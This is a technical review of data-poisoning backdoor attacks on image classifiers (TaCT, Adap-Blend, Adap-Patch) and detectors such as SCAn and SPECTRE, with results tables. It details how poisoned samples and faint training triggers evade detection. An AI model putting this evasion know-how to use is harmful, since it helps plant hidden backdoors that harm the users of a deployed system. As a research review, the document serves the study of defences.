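| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary attack | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
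| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

A false positive rate of 77.5% means that activation clustering flagged about 33 of the 42 clean classes along with the poisoned one. Tang and colleagues ranked the classes by silhouette score, the least reliable of the three rules Chen and colleagues proposed, so the result may understate how well the clustering can work. But the same rule made no mistakes on ordinary attacks, so the cover samples contributed to the errors.

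Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet all rely on the trigger working on any image, although they don't look for groups of representations. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class, and it flags the class if the pattern is abnormally small. A TaCT trigger is not such a pattern because it works only on images from the source class. At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes and 3,096 clean classes.

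STRIP overlays an incoming image with random clean images and treats it as an attack if the prediction hardly changes. When a trigger works on only one source class, most overlays come from other classes and dilute the source-class features that the backdoor needs. Tang and colleagues also tried STRIP with only source-class overlays, although a real defender could not identify that class. This version still raised false alarms on 54.2% of clean GTSRB images.

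SentiNet cuts out the region that decided the prediction and pastes it onto other images to test whether their labels change too. A source-specific trigger changes few of them, so SentiNet failed even when given the trigger's exact location.

Tang and colleagues wrote that spectral signatures also fails against TaCT, but left the result out for lack of space. They argued that the method is a special case of activation clustering that keeps two principal components. This isn't quite right, because spectral signatures does no clustering. The method may well have failed in this experiment simply because payload samples made up too much of the target class, regardless of the cover samples. An average GTSRB class has about 900 images, so 800 payload samples would make up nearly half of an average target class, about the share at which the method failed in Tamang's test.

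### Separating identity from variation

Tang and colleagues also proposed a detector that does catch TaCT, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn). It uses information from all classes to test each one.

The idea is easiest to follow with faces. A photograph depends on who is in it and on things like pose, lighting and expression. A smile changes one person's face in much the same way as another's, so a defender can learn how photographs vary from any set of people and apply that to a new person. SCAn treats a representation $r$ of an image from class $t$ as

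$$r=\mu_t+\varepsilon,\qquad \mu_t\sim N(0,S_\mu),\quad \varepsilon\sim N(0,S_\varepsilon).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of the class and $\varepsilon$, a vector in this formula rather than the share of poison, is the variation of the particular image. SCAn assumes that the representation splits into these two independent parts and that the variation has the same distribution in every class. A poisoned target class then has two identities, $\mu_1$ for its clean images and $\mu_2$ for the payload samples, with the same distribution of variation around each.

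The method has four steps:

1. Estimate $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$ on a small set of clean images by expectation-maximisation. This procedure alternates between estimating the identity and variation parts under the current covariance matrices and recomputing the matrices from those parts.
2. Split every class of the suspect data into two groups. Start from random groups, estimate $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, compute the direction $v=S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, and reassign each image according to whether $v^\top r$ falls above or below the midpoint between the two identities. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
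3. Compare how well two groups and one group fit the class, with a likelihood ratio.
4. Flag a class whose ratio is far out of line with those of the other classes.

Step 2 assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, so it amounts to running activation clustering's 2-means step on representations whitened with $S_\varepsilon$.

The likelihood ratio for class $t$ is

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\right],$$

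where $j$ is 1 or 2, depending on the group of $r$. This is the total squared distance of the images from a single centre, minus their total squared distance from their own group's centre. The final score is

$$J_t^*=\frac{|J_t-\operatorname{median}(J)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{MAD}(J)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a class's $J$ from the median class. (Tang and colleagues first standardise $J_t$ with constants that are the same for every class, which cancel here.) SCAn flags a class if its score exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4.

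### What the score measures

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, simplified the likelihood ratio. If a class contains $n_1$ clean images and $n_2$ payload samples, $N$ in all, and SCAn separates them correctly, then

$$J=\frac{n_1n_2}{N}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

So $J$ depends on the number of images in each group and on the squared distance between the two means, measured against the spread of clean images. In the previous section's example, 5,000 clean images and 125 poisoned ones, shifted by 6 standard deviations along a direction that PCA missed, give a $J$ of about $122\times 36$, or 4,400. As with SPECTRE, the large variance along the other direction doesn't matter, but SCAn takes the clean covariance from known clean images of all classes.

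A clean class also gets a positive $J$, because the procedure always makes two groups. Cutting a single normally distributed cloud through the middle gives two halves whose means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and $J$ is about $0.64N$. For 5,000 images that is roughly 3,200, not far below 4,400. SCAn therefore has to compare classes with one another, and it can detect poison only when a class contains enough of it. In the example, with the shift at 6, the cut that isolates the poison gives a higher $J$ than a cut through the middle only if poison makes up more than about 1.8% of the class.

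Against TaCT, SCAn did far better than the other detectors. At a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned GTSRB classes, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean ones, or about one class in every sixteen networks. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no clean classes. It also identified the poisoned classes for four different triggers on ILSVRC2012, a large set of general object photographs, and on MegaFace, a set of faces.

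This success means that TaCT does not merge the two groups, since their means still differ when distances are scaled by the variation in the clean data. The plots of the first two principal components could not show this difference, just as similar plots hid the small pixel attacks that SPECTRE caught.

The tested attacks were also fairly easy for SCAn to detect. When half of a class is poison, a shift of 6 gives a $J$ of $9N$, fourteen times that of a clean class. Tang and colleagues did not report how well SCAn detects a TaCT attack with only a few payload samples.

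### What SCAn needs from the defender

Unlike spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, SCAn requires some images that the defender knows to be clean. Tang and colleagues first gave it 10% of each data set, but it still identified the target class with 0.3%. It also worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned.

SCAn can also check images one at a time once the model is in use, by adding each to its class and repeating the split. At the 95% setting, this method raised false alarms on 0.32% of clean GTSRB images, but it needs about 50 attack images before it is reliable. Ma and colleagues object that an intruder could get past a face-recognition gate dozens of times before SCAn detected the attack. For this reason, *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) tests SCAn only on complete training sets.

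### Attempts to evade it

An attacker who knew $S_\varepsilon$ might design a trigger whose shift SCAn would not detect. To test whether an attacker could estimate this matrix, Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same data, architecture and settings but different random starting weights. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves, so the researchers concluded that an attacker could not estimate the victim's matrix by training a substitute network.

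That conclusion may be too strong. Reordering a network's hidden units changes $S_\varepsilon$ a great deal but leaves $J$ unchanged, because the representations and the matrix change together. $J$ is also unchanged by any other invertible linear transformation of the representations. The same trigger could therefore score similarly on two networks with very different matrices. The experiment did not test whether a trigger designed on one network would evade SCAn on another.

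The researchers also searched directly for a trigger that would lower the target class's score. They started with a random trigger, then repeatedly ran the attack, computed the score, and adjusted the trigger to lower it. The score did not fall after 10,000 repetitions, which took a month on two graphics processors. The size of the trigger hardly changed either, so the search may have made little progress of any kind, and a better search might lower the score.

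Poisoning many classes at once was more effective. SCAn compares each class with the median class, so an attacker can make poisoned classes less conspicuous by adding triggers for other target classes. With 1% of the data as a clean reference, SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes at eight triggers. It did better with a larger reference, detecting attacks on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes when 18% of the dataset was known to be clean.

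When an attack poisons more than half the classes, the median class is poisoned too, so comparing classes with the median no longer works. But that many backdoors interfere with each other and with the main task. On ILSVRC2012, an attack on more than half the classes reduced clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, which a defender might notice, and reduced the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

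### Do all classes vary in the same way?

The assumption of shared variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs, where lighting and camera angle affect every class alike. It is less obvious for a data set that mixes animals and vehicles, because a pose such as a cat curling up has no equivalent in trucks. In their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) caution that the assumption may hold only in some cases and that SCAn is specific to image classification. Tang and colleagues found an exception in MegaFace, where some classes contained both baby and adult photographs of the same person. These two natural subgroups make a class look somewhat like a poisoned one, and such classes scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

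Ma and colleagues used a standard statistical test to check SCAn's assumption that representations are normally distributed, and about 60% of the features failed. This figure overstates the problem for SCAn, because with enough data such a test detects even slight departures from normality, and SCAn only needs the two groups' means to be far enough apart.

SCAn performed much worse on GTSRB against dynamic triggers, which differ from image to image. With ordinary triggers, it found 95.9% of poisoned classes, and 96.5% of the classes it flagged were poisoned. With dynamic triggers, those figures fell to 44.2% and 31.7%. However, the dynamic attacker trains the trigger generator together with the model, which makes this a training-control attack, a kind SCAn was not designed to stop.

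That test alone doesn't show which assumption failed. Varied triggers may give the payload samples a different spread from clean images, but they may also bring the two means together, which would make $J$ small even if the spreads were identical. An experiment on Beatrix, Ma and colleagues' own detector, narrows this down a little. Beatrix normally compares two groups with a test that makes no assumption about their distributions. The researchers replaced only this test, using a distance between means that assumes normal distributions, as SCAn does. The detector's F1 score (which combines the share of poisoned classes found with the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10. So comparing means was a weak point, at least for triggers of this kind. For a fixed trigger like TaCT's, the evidence suggests that the assumptions are close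 enough to find the poisoned class.

SCAn is worse at finding the poisoned images within a class than at finding the class itself. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran SCAn on TaCT and reproduced its ability to find poisoned classes, flagging 96.7% of poisoned GTSRB classes and 4.8% of clean ones. But within the poisoned classes, SCAn marked only 33.4% of the payload samples as poison, along with 52.2% of the clean images, which is worse than picking half the images at random. Activation clustering, when told which class to examine, marked 82.9% of the payload samples and 16.5% of the clean images.

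SCAn's figures were just as poor for an ordinary BadNets attack (35.0% and 52.1%), so the cover samples were not the cause. SCAn may have put clean images on both sides of its split, or Wang, Li and colleagues may have run it incorrectly. A defender who wants to clean a data set, not just detect poisoning, has reason to check the split before deleting anything. Tang and colleagues' offline tests measured only whether SCAn flagged the right classes.

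### What the attacker gives up

The most obvious drawback of a source-specific trigger is that it works on fewer inputs. For example, if a backdoor in a face-recognition system works only when one particular person wears certain sunglasses, an accomplice can't use it by wearing the same pair.

The attacker also has to alter more images. In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, 200 payload samples were enough for an ordinary trigger to succeed on 99.6% of source-class images. When they tested TaCT against detectors on the same data, they used 800 payload samples and 400 cover samples. They did not report how few of each would be enough.

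Source-specific attacks also face a trade-off between succeeding on the source class and avoiding misfires on other classes. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured this for a basic source-specific attack that uses the same trigger on payload and cover samples. The attack succeeded on 92.8% of source-class images on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on GTSRB, but misfired on 13.7% and 15.1% of triggered images from other classes, considerably more than TaCT did with 1% cover samples. Adding cover samples reduced both successes and misfires, while adding payload samples increased both. Using more source classes also increased both, presumably because the network comes closer to learning a trigger that works on any class.

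The trade-off was much worse on a face-recognition task with sunglasses as the trigger. When Wang, Gao and colleagues kept misfires at zero, the basic attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time. They suspect the network was hard to train to respond in opposite ways to the same glasses on different faces.

They eased the conflict by making the trigger faint on payload samples and solid on cover samples. The network learns to react to even a faint trigger on the source class and to ignore even a solid one on other classes. At test time, the attacker uses the solid version. The face attack then succeeded 86.1% of the time, still without misfires. On CIFAR-10, success rose to 95.3% and misfires fell to 1.5%.

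The faint trigger also made the attack harder for SCAn to detect. In their tests, SCAn flagged 64% of the CIFAR-10 data sets and 61% of the GTSRB data sets poisoned with the basic attack, far fewer than Tang and colleagues had found. With the faint trigger, it flagged 35% and 31%. This attack doesn't change the training objective, so an attacker who can only poison the data could use it.

Another version builds the trigger out of features that the network associates with the target class, so that payload samples resemble clean target images in representation space. SCAn flagged 3% of those data sets on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB. For this version, Wang, Gao and colleagues added a term to the training loss, because without it the attack succeeded less often and clean accuracy was lower. An attacker who supplies only data cannot change the loss, and it is unclear from the detection results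 how much of the effect is due to the trigger and how much to the altered loss.

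## The design of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

TaCT's cover samples stop a network from relying on the trigger alone, but SCAn can still find the poisoned classes. Qi and colleagues asked whether every poison-only attack has to leave a gap between poisoned and clean representations, and built Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch as counterexamples. "Adap" is short for "adaptive", because the attacks target a known family of defences. Both attacks keep the correct labels on some triggered images, picked at random from all classes, and use weaker and more varied triggers in training than at test time.

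### The labelling rule

The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class and then leaves each label to chance. An image of class $y$ gets the label

$$\tilde y=\begin{cases}t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta,\\ y & \text{with probability } \eta,\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the target class and $\eta$ is the conservatism ratio. Images that receive the target label are payload samples, and images that keep their own label are regularization samples. With $\eta=0$ the rule gives an ordinary attack.

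On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend uses 150 payload and 150 regularization samples, and Adap-Patch uses 150 payload and 300 regularization samples. The attacker therefore alters two or three times as many images as in an ordinary attack with the same payload. Qi and colleagues count only the payload samples as malicious, since the others couldn't install a backdoor by themselves. The regularization samples are hard to find because they are spread over all the classes, with about 15 in each class of 5,000 images in Adap-Blend. A filter that removed only the payload samples would leave images that train the final model to ignore the trigger.

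### Why the trigger alone is not enough

Suppose the target class is "bird" and the training set has seven images. The last two columns show how two simple rules do on each image. The first rule outputs "bird" whenever the trigger is present and otherwise classifies the image by its content, while the second always classifies by content.

| Image | Trigger | Training label | Trigger means "bird" | Ignore the trigger |
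|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | no | bird | right | right |
| Plane 1 | no | plane | right | right |
| Frog 1 | no | frog | right | right |
| Plane 2 | yes | bird | right | wrong |
| Frog 2 | yes | bird | right | wrong |
| Plane 3 | yes | plane | wrong | right |
| Frog 3 | yes | frog | wrong | right |

In an ordinary attack, the last two rows would be missing and the first rule would fit every row. Here, neither rule fits every row. Even a rule that combines the trigger with the object's class fails, because planes 2 and 3 have the same trigger and class but different labels.

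The network's last layer receives only the representation, so the network has to represent these two planes differently, and it can do so only by using details that differ between the two pictures. If plane 2 is flying past a dark cloud and plane 3 is parked on a runway, the network could treat the trigger as moderate evidence for "bird" and use the cloud to decide the label. Qi and colleagues therefore expect the representation of a payload sample to become a more balanced mixture of trigger and content.

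Their claim that the network must rely on both is slightly too strong, because a large network could also memorise plane 2 by its cloud and ignore the trigger, just as it can memorise an ordinary labelling mistake. But the trigger is still useful evidence. If the attacker draws evenly from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 55% of the triggered images in Adap-Blend have the target label, including the regularization samples that really belong to that class, compared with about 10% of all images in the data.

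### A limit on the trigger's strength

A short calculation shows how regularization samples limit the trigger's signal. Let $m$ be the lead that an image's content gives its true class over the target class, measured in the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Let $s$ be the amount by which the trigger shifts this lead towards the target class. The network's odds for the target class against the true class are then $e^{s-m}$. If the network can't tell payload samples from regularization samples, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when these odds match the odds in the labels:

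$$s=m+\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

In an ordinary attack, $\eta$ is 0 and no finite $s$ is large enough, so training keeps strengthening the trigger's signal. At $\eta=1/2$, the best value is $s=m$, where the trigger exactly cancels the content. At $\eta=2/3$, the best value is $s=m-0.69$.

Real networks do memorise individual training images, so this account covers only what they learn about the trigger in general. A new image has no memorised details, so its classification depends on that general learning. At $\eta=1/2$, a new image with the training trigger is equally likely to be assigned to its true class or the target class, which is why regularization weakens the attack. When Qi and colleagues kept Adap-Blend's regularization samples but used the same full trigger in training and testing, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. This is close to the predicted 50%, though a match in a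 single configuration could be luck.

*ReVeil* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately uses this conflict. The attacker adds noise to some triggered images and labels them correctly, which suppresses the backdoor. The other triggered images keep their false labels, so the association between the trigger and the target class remains, though suppressed.

### Random samples and cover samples

Even with TaCT's cover samples, a network can fit the whole training set with the simple rule that any stop sign with the trigger is labeled "speed limit". A deep network can learn this combination as a separate feature and give it any weight without misclassifying the cover samples, because none of them are stop signs. Regularization samples come from every class, so they include every combination of trigger and class found in the payload samples. If the network gave such a combination a large weight,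 it would misclassify the regularization samples that contain it.

One experiment by Qi and colleagues is consistent with this difference. They ran TaCT with the four patches from Adap-Patch and two cover samples for every payload sample, and SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of the payload samples. But TaCT takes its payload samples from a single source class, which makes them more alike regardless of the cover samples. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of random labelling.

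Cover samples like TaCT's reduce attack success less than random regularization samples do. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that adding them to a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 cut misfires on other classes from 36.4% to 4.3%, while success on the source class fell only from 93.0% to 92.0%. These cover samples come only from other classes, so they don't conflict with the payload samples in the source class. Random regularization samples conflict with payload samples in every class, so the attacker has to recover the lost success some other way.

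### Weak triggers in training, the full trigger at test time

Regularization samples limit the trigger's effect only at the strength used in training. If the attacker puts a faint or partial trigger in the training images and the full trigger in a test image, the test image contains more evidence for the target class than any regularization sample did. Qi and colleagues call triggers that differ in this way asymmetric. The training set has no examples of the full trigger for a filter to examine.

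The idea of weakening the trigger in the training data goes back to Blend, a 2017 attack by Xinyun Chen and colleagues that overlays a faint picture on the whole image. They weakened it for a different reason, to make people looking through the data less likely to notice it.

Adap-Blend is a modification of Blend, which had the lowest silhouette score of the six established attacks that Qi and colleagues tested. Blend mixes a picture $T$ into an image $x$:

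$$\tilde x=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha T.$$

On CIFAR-10, $T$ is a Hello Kitty cartoon. Adap-Blend uses an opacity $\alpha$ of 0.15 in training and 0.2 at test time. It also divides the cartoon into a grid of 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image, but uses the whole cartoon at test time. The conservatism ratio is 1/2.

Adap-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one of them, at an opacity between 20% and 50%, and each test image gets two at full opacity. The conservatism ratio is higher, at 2/3, because patches usually cause more separation than blended pictures. For larger photographs, Qi and colleagues replaced the cartoon with random noise and made the training patches fully opaque, because the original triggers were too weak.

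In Adap-Blend, a test image contains twice as many pieces of the trigger as a training image, at 4/3 of the opacity, so the trigger should change the test image about 2.7 times as much. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured total pixel changes on CIFAR-10 of 87 in training and 232 at test time, which matches the expected ratio. For Adap-Patch, they measured 22.5 and 74.1, a ratio of 3.3.

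If the trigger's effect on the scores grew in proportion to its strength, an $s$ equal to $m$ in training would become $2.7m$ at test time, and the target class would easily have the highest score. The effect may grow faster than that. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a small model with a single neuron that responds to the square of its input along one direction. Poisoning favours the trigger's direction, so the neuron becomes a trigger detector. After training, a trigger 2.7 times as strong produces about seven times the squared response.

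Their model also suggests why faint training triggers can install a backdoor. If an attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, keeping the same success rate requires a trigger ten times as strong when the attacked model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong when it learns its features. However, every triggered example in their model has the target label, so it describes ordinary attacks and does not directly cover regularization.

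### Scattering the payload samples

Using different triggers on different training images is also meant to keep the payload samples from forming one compact group. Adap-Patch's four patches work like the pixels of an $m$-way trigger. If they shift representations in perpendicular directions, the variance they add is divided among those four directions.

Training images in Adap-Blend have more trigger pieces in common. Two images that each carry eight of the 16 pieces share four on average. If the pieces shift an image's latent representation in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts, half the squared length of a typical shift is common to all the payload samples. The other half differs from image to image and is spread over 15 directions. The masks therefore leave a substantial common shift, which the defender could find if the regularization samples did not limit it.

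As with $m$-way triggers, varying the patches or pieces helps only if the network represents them differently. Qi and colleagues present the scattering as an intuition and do not measure it separately.

Two later studies are relevant to the idea, though neither measures scattering within the target class. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) mixed the triggers of four attacks at random across the poisoned examples. The network learned these examples more slowly than those of a plain Blend attack, and its uncertainty about them was closer to its uncertainty about clean examples.

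*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) applied Adap-Blend's masking and fading to a different trigger. Many poisoned examples escaped the paper's detector, but most of these had weak triggers, and the detector caught most of those with strong triggers. The examples that are easiest to hide may therefore contribute least to the backdoor.

### Intuition and evidence

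Qi and colleagues describe the reasoning behind their design as heuristic, and their experiments test only some of it. When they removed the regularization samples from Adap-Blend, the SPECTRE filter caught far more of the payload. Without the weaker, partial triggers, the attack succeeded less often and SPECTRE also caught more of the payload. Adding regularization samples to an $m$-way attack made that attack harder to detect. These results are good evidence that both parts of the design help the attacker.

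Removing the trigger changes gives weaker evidence about how they help, because it took away the masks and the fading together. The result therefore doesn't show whether scattering the trigger or making its signal fainter matters more. The researchers also didn't measure how much of a payload sample's representation comes from the trigger and how much from the content, so the "balanced mixture" remains a conjecture.

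The argument also has a gap, because nothing in training pulls payload samples towards genuine images of the target class. Regularization samples discourage a strong trigger signal, but a plane image with the trigger only has to land on the "bird" side of the decision boundary, and it can do so far from any real bird image. Qi and colleagues used the true poison labels to find the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean samples, and the two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. They leave open whether a poison-only attack can remove this difference completely.

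The groups may also separate less simply because the network has learned the backdoor less well. *FLARE* (2024) argues that filters based on the last hidden layer succeed partly because most backdoors are easy to learn, and regularization samples make a backdoor harder to learn. Tajalli and colleagues likewise warn that triggered images may stay close to clean ones because the attack failed. They checked this by excluding models with an attack success rate below 60%. Adap-Patch still had the least conspicuous representations of ten attacks, but only two of its eight configurations met that threshold.

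One of Tajalli and colleagues' measures helps distinguish mixing from scattering. For each source class, it divides the combined spread of the poisoned images and the clean target images by the distance between the two groups' centres, so higher values mean more overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Patch scored 3.42 and BadNets 0.63, and both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The overlap therefore isn't just due to payload samples from different classes lying in different places. But the four patches could still scatter the images within each class, and they computed the measure on two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which distort distances.

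In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat the two parts of the design as techniques that an attacker can apply to almost any trigger. They call the correctly labelled triggered images "Laundry" and the partial training triggers "Slow Release". They say defenders could already counter each technique alone, but the combination defeats detectors that rely on distances between representations. Their "Laundry" category includes both TaCT's cover samples and the random regularization samples, although only the random ones stop the model from learning a simple rule based on trigger and class.

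## What the tests of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch found

Qi and colleagues tested both attacks against spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. In the main experiment they poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, trained ResNet-20 networks and averaged the results over three runs. For comparison, they ran six established attacks with the same payload. Earlier sections covered BadNets, Blend, TaCT and CL, which distorts images and keeps their correct labels. The other two, ISSBA and Dynamic, use a trigger that differs from image to image.

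Data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images, can change a filter's results a lot, and a defender doesn't know in advance whether to use it. Qi and colleagues therefore trained detection models with and without it, and reported the better result for each filter. This favours the filters, so their failures are more convincing.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Success, no filter | Spectral signatures removed | Activation clustering removed | SCAn removed | SPECTRE removed | Success after SPECTRE |
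|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| CL | 0.40 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
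| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the payload in all six established attacks, but almost none of it in Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The other filters didn't stop these two attacks either. The lowest success rates after any filter were 62.0% for Adap-Blend and 93.1% for Adap-Patch, both after spectral signatures. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

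### Which failures count

Some of the zeros in the table are weak evidence that the new design works. Activation clustering and SCAn also removed none of the plain Blend payload, so their failure on Adap-Blend could just mean that 150 blended images are too few for them to detect. This explanation is supported by a further test in which Qi and colleagues used 300 poisoned images for plain Blend, and activation clustering removed 85.3% of them and SCAn 94.7%.

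The figures near one third and two thirds probably average runs in which the filter worked with runs in which it failed, rather than reflecting partial success in each run. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the CL payload, and the attack then succeeded 62.2% of the time, about two thirds of its original rate, as one would expect if the filter removed everything in one run and nothing in the other two. An average over three runs is only a rough guide to how often the filter works.

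Spectral signatures gives a more useful comparison, since it removed 53.8% of Blend's payload and only 13.3% of Adap-Blend's. But it was a weak filter here to begin with, since TaCT still succeeded 96.4% of the time after losing 62.9% of its payload. Spectral signatures deletes 225 images from a target class of about 5,150, so deleting images at random would remove about 4.4% of the payload. It removed two to three times that share from the new attacks, so their poison still left a faint trace.

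The evidence for the new attacks comes mainly from tests against SPECTRE, which caught none of Adap-Patch's payload samples in three runs. This is oddly low. SPECTRE deletes images from only one class, here 225 of them. Deleting that many at random from the target class would have caught six or seven payload samples per run, or about 20 in total. Most likely SPECTRE picked the wrong class, although it would also have caught none if the payload samples lay unusually close to the centre of the target class.

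Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, later gave SPECTRE the correct target class and the number of poisoned images, and it removed 83.4% of Adap-Blend's payload on CIFAR-10. But they also used 500 payload samples and a larger network, which may account for much of the improvement over earlier results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SPECTRE removed only 17.2% with the same information.

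### Taking the attack apart

Adap-Patch and BadNets use different triggers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the regularization samples. Qi and colleagues therefore built a "K-trigger" attack with the same training and test triggers as Adap-Patch but no regularization samples. They also ran an $m$-way pixel attack with and without regularization samples.

| Attack | Regularization samples | Success, no filter | Spectral signatures removed | Activation clustering removed | SCAn removed | SPECTRE removed |
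|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-trigger | no | 100.0% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Adap-Patch | yes | 98.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $m$-way | no | 87.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 64.0% |
| $m$-way | yes | 73.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

These pairs are the paper's best evidence that correctly labelled triggered images hide the payload. Using four different faint patches alone wasn't enough to hide it, since SCAn and SPECTRE still caught over 90% of the K-trigger payload. Activation clustering caught none of the payload in either version of either attack, so its results again don't show whether the regularization samples help.

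The new attacks alter more images in total than the established ones, which might seem to give them an unfair advantage. Qi and colleagues reran five of the established attacks with 300 poisoned images each, as many as Adap-Blend alters in all. SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison every time. (As they point out, this comparison is unfair in the other direction, because all 300 images now carry the target label and larger payloads are easier to find.)

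For Adap-Blend, they removed each half of the design separately. Together with plain Blend, this gives all four combinations:

| Training trigger | Regularization samples | Success, no filter | SPECTRE removed | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Faint and partial | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Full | 150 | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Faint and partial | 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

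The regularization samples hid the payload samples better than the weaker triggers did, but they lowered the attack's success rate by 37 percentage points when the trigger was the same in training and testing. Using a stronger trigger at test time recovered about two thirds of that loss. With weaker triggers alone, an average of 49 payload samples remained after SPECTRE's filtering, but the attack still failed, apparently because the images were too few and their faint, partial triggers too weak to reinstall the backdoor.

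### Stealth against success

Qi and colleagues then varied the number of regularization samples in Adap-Blend while keeping the payload at 150.

| Regularization samples | Success, no filter | SPECTRE removed | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
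| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Adding regularization samples, up to about 150 or 200, makes the attack stealthier but less successful. Beyond that, SPECTRE already detects no poison, so more samples only weaken the attack. The last column is noisy, since with 200 regularization samples the attack succeeded more often after filtering than before, even though the filter had removed no poison. Differences of a few points between rows therefore probably mean little.

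How much success an attacker gives up depends a lot on the trigger and the data. Adap-Patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 1.2 points lower than the K-trigger attack's. Tajalli and colleagues tested both adaptive attacks on ResNet-18 with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Adap-Patch's success rate was 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% on two sets of larger photographs. Adap-Blend's fell less, from 87.9% on CIFAR-10 to 82.0% on CIFAR-100. Across the ten attacks they studied, the configurations that were hardest to distinguish in representation space tended to succeed less often.

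### Too few images and too many

Poisoning fewer images is not a substitute for regularization. When Qi and colleagues cut plain Blend to 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%.

Adap-Blend was much weaker with fewer payload samples, succeeding 58.2% of the time with 100 and only 18.1% with 50. This may explain why spectral signatures lowered its success from 76.5% to 62.0% by removing only about 20 of the 150 images. Adap-Patch was less sensitive to the number of samples and succeeded 75.1% of the time with 50.

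The payload also has an upper limit. When Qi and colleagues raised the payload to 1,000 samples, and the regularization samples in proportion, both attacks became much easier to detect. For Adap-Blend, elimination stayed below 30% only up to about 200 payload samples. The attack is weak below 100, so its useful payload range is rather narrow, from about 0.2% to 0.4% of the training set.

They suggest that with so many triggered images the network learns a strong trigger signal despite the regularization. That may be true, but the covariance formula from the earlier sections gives a simpler reason. Raising the payload from 150 to 1,000 increases its share of the target class from 3% to 17%, so $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ grows about fivefold. The same shift then adds about five times as much variance, even if the network represents the trigger no more strongly.

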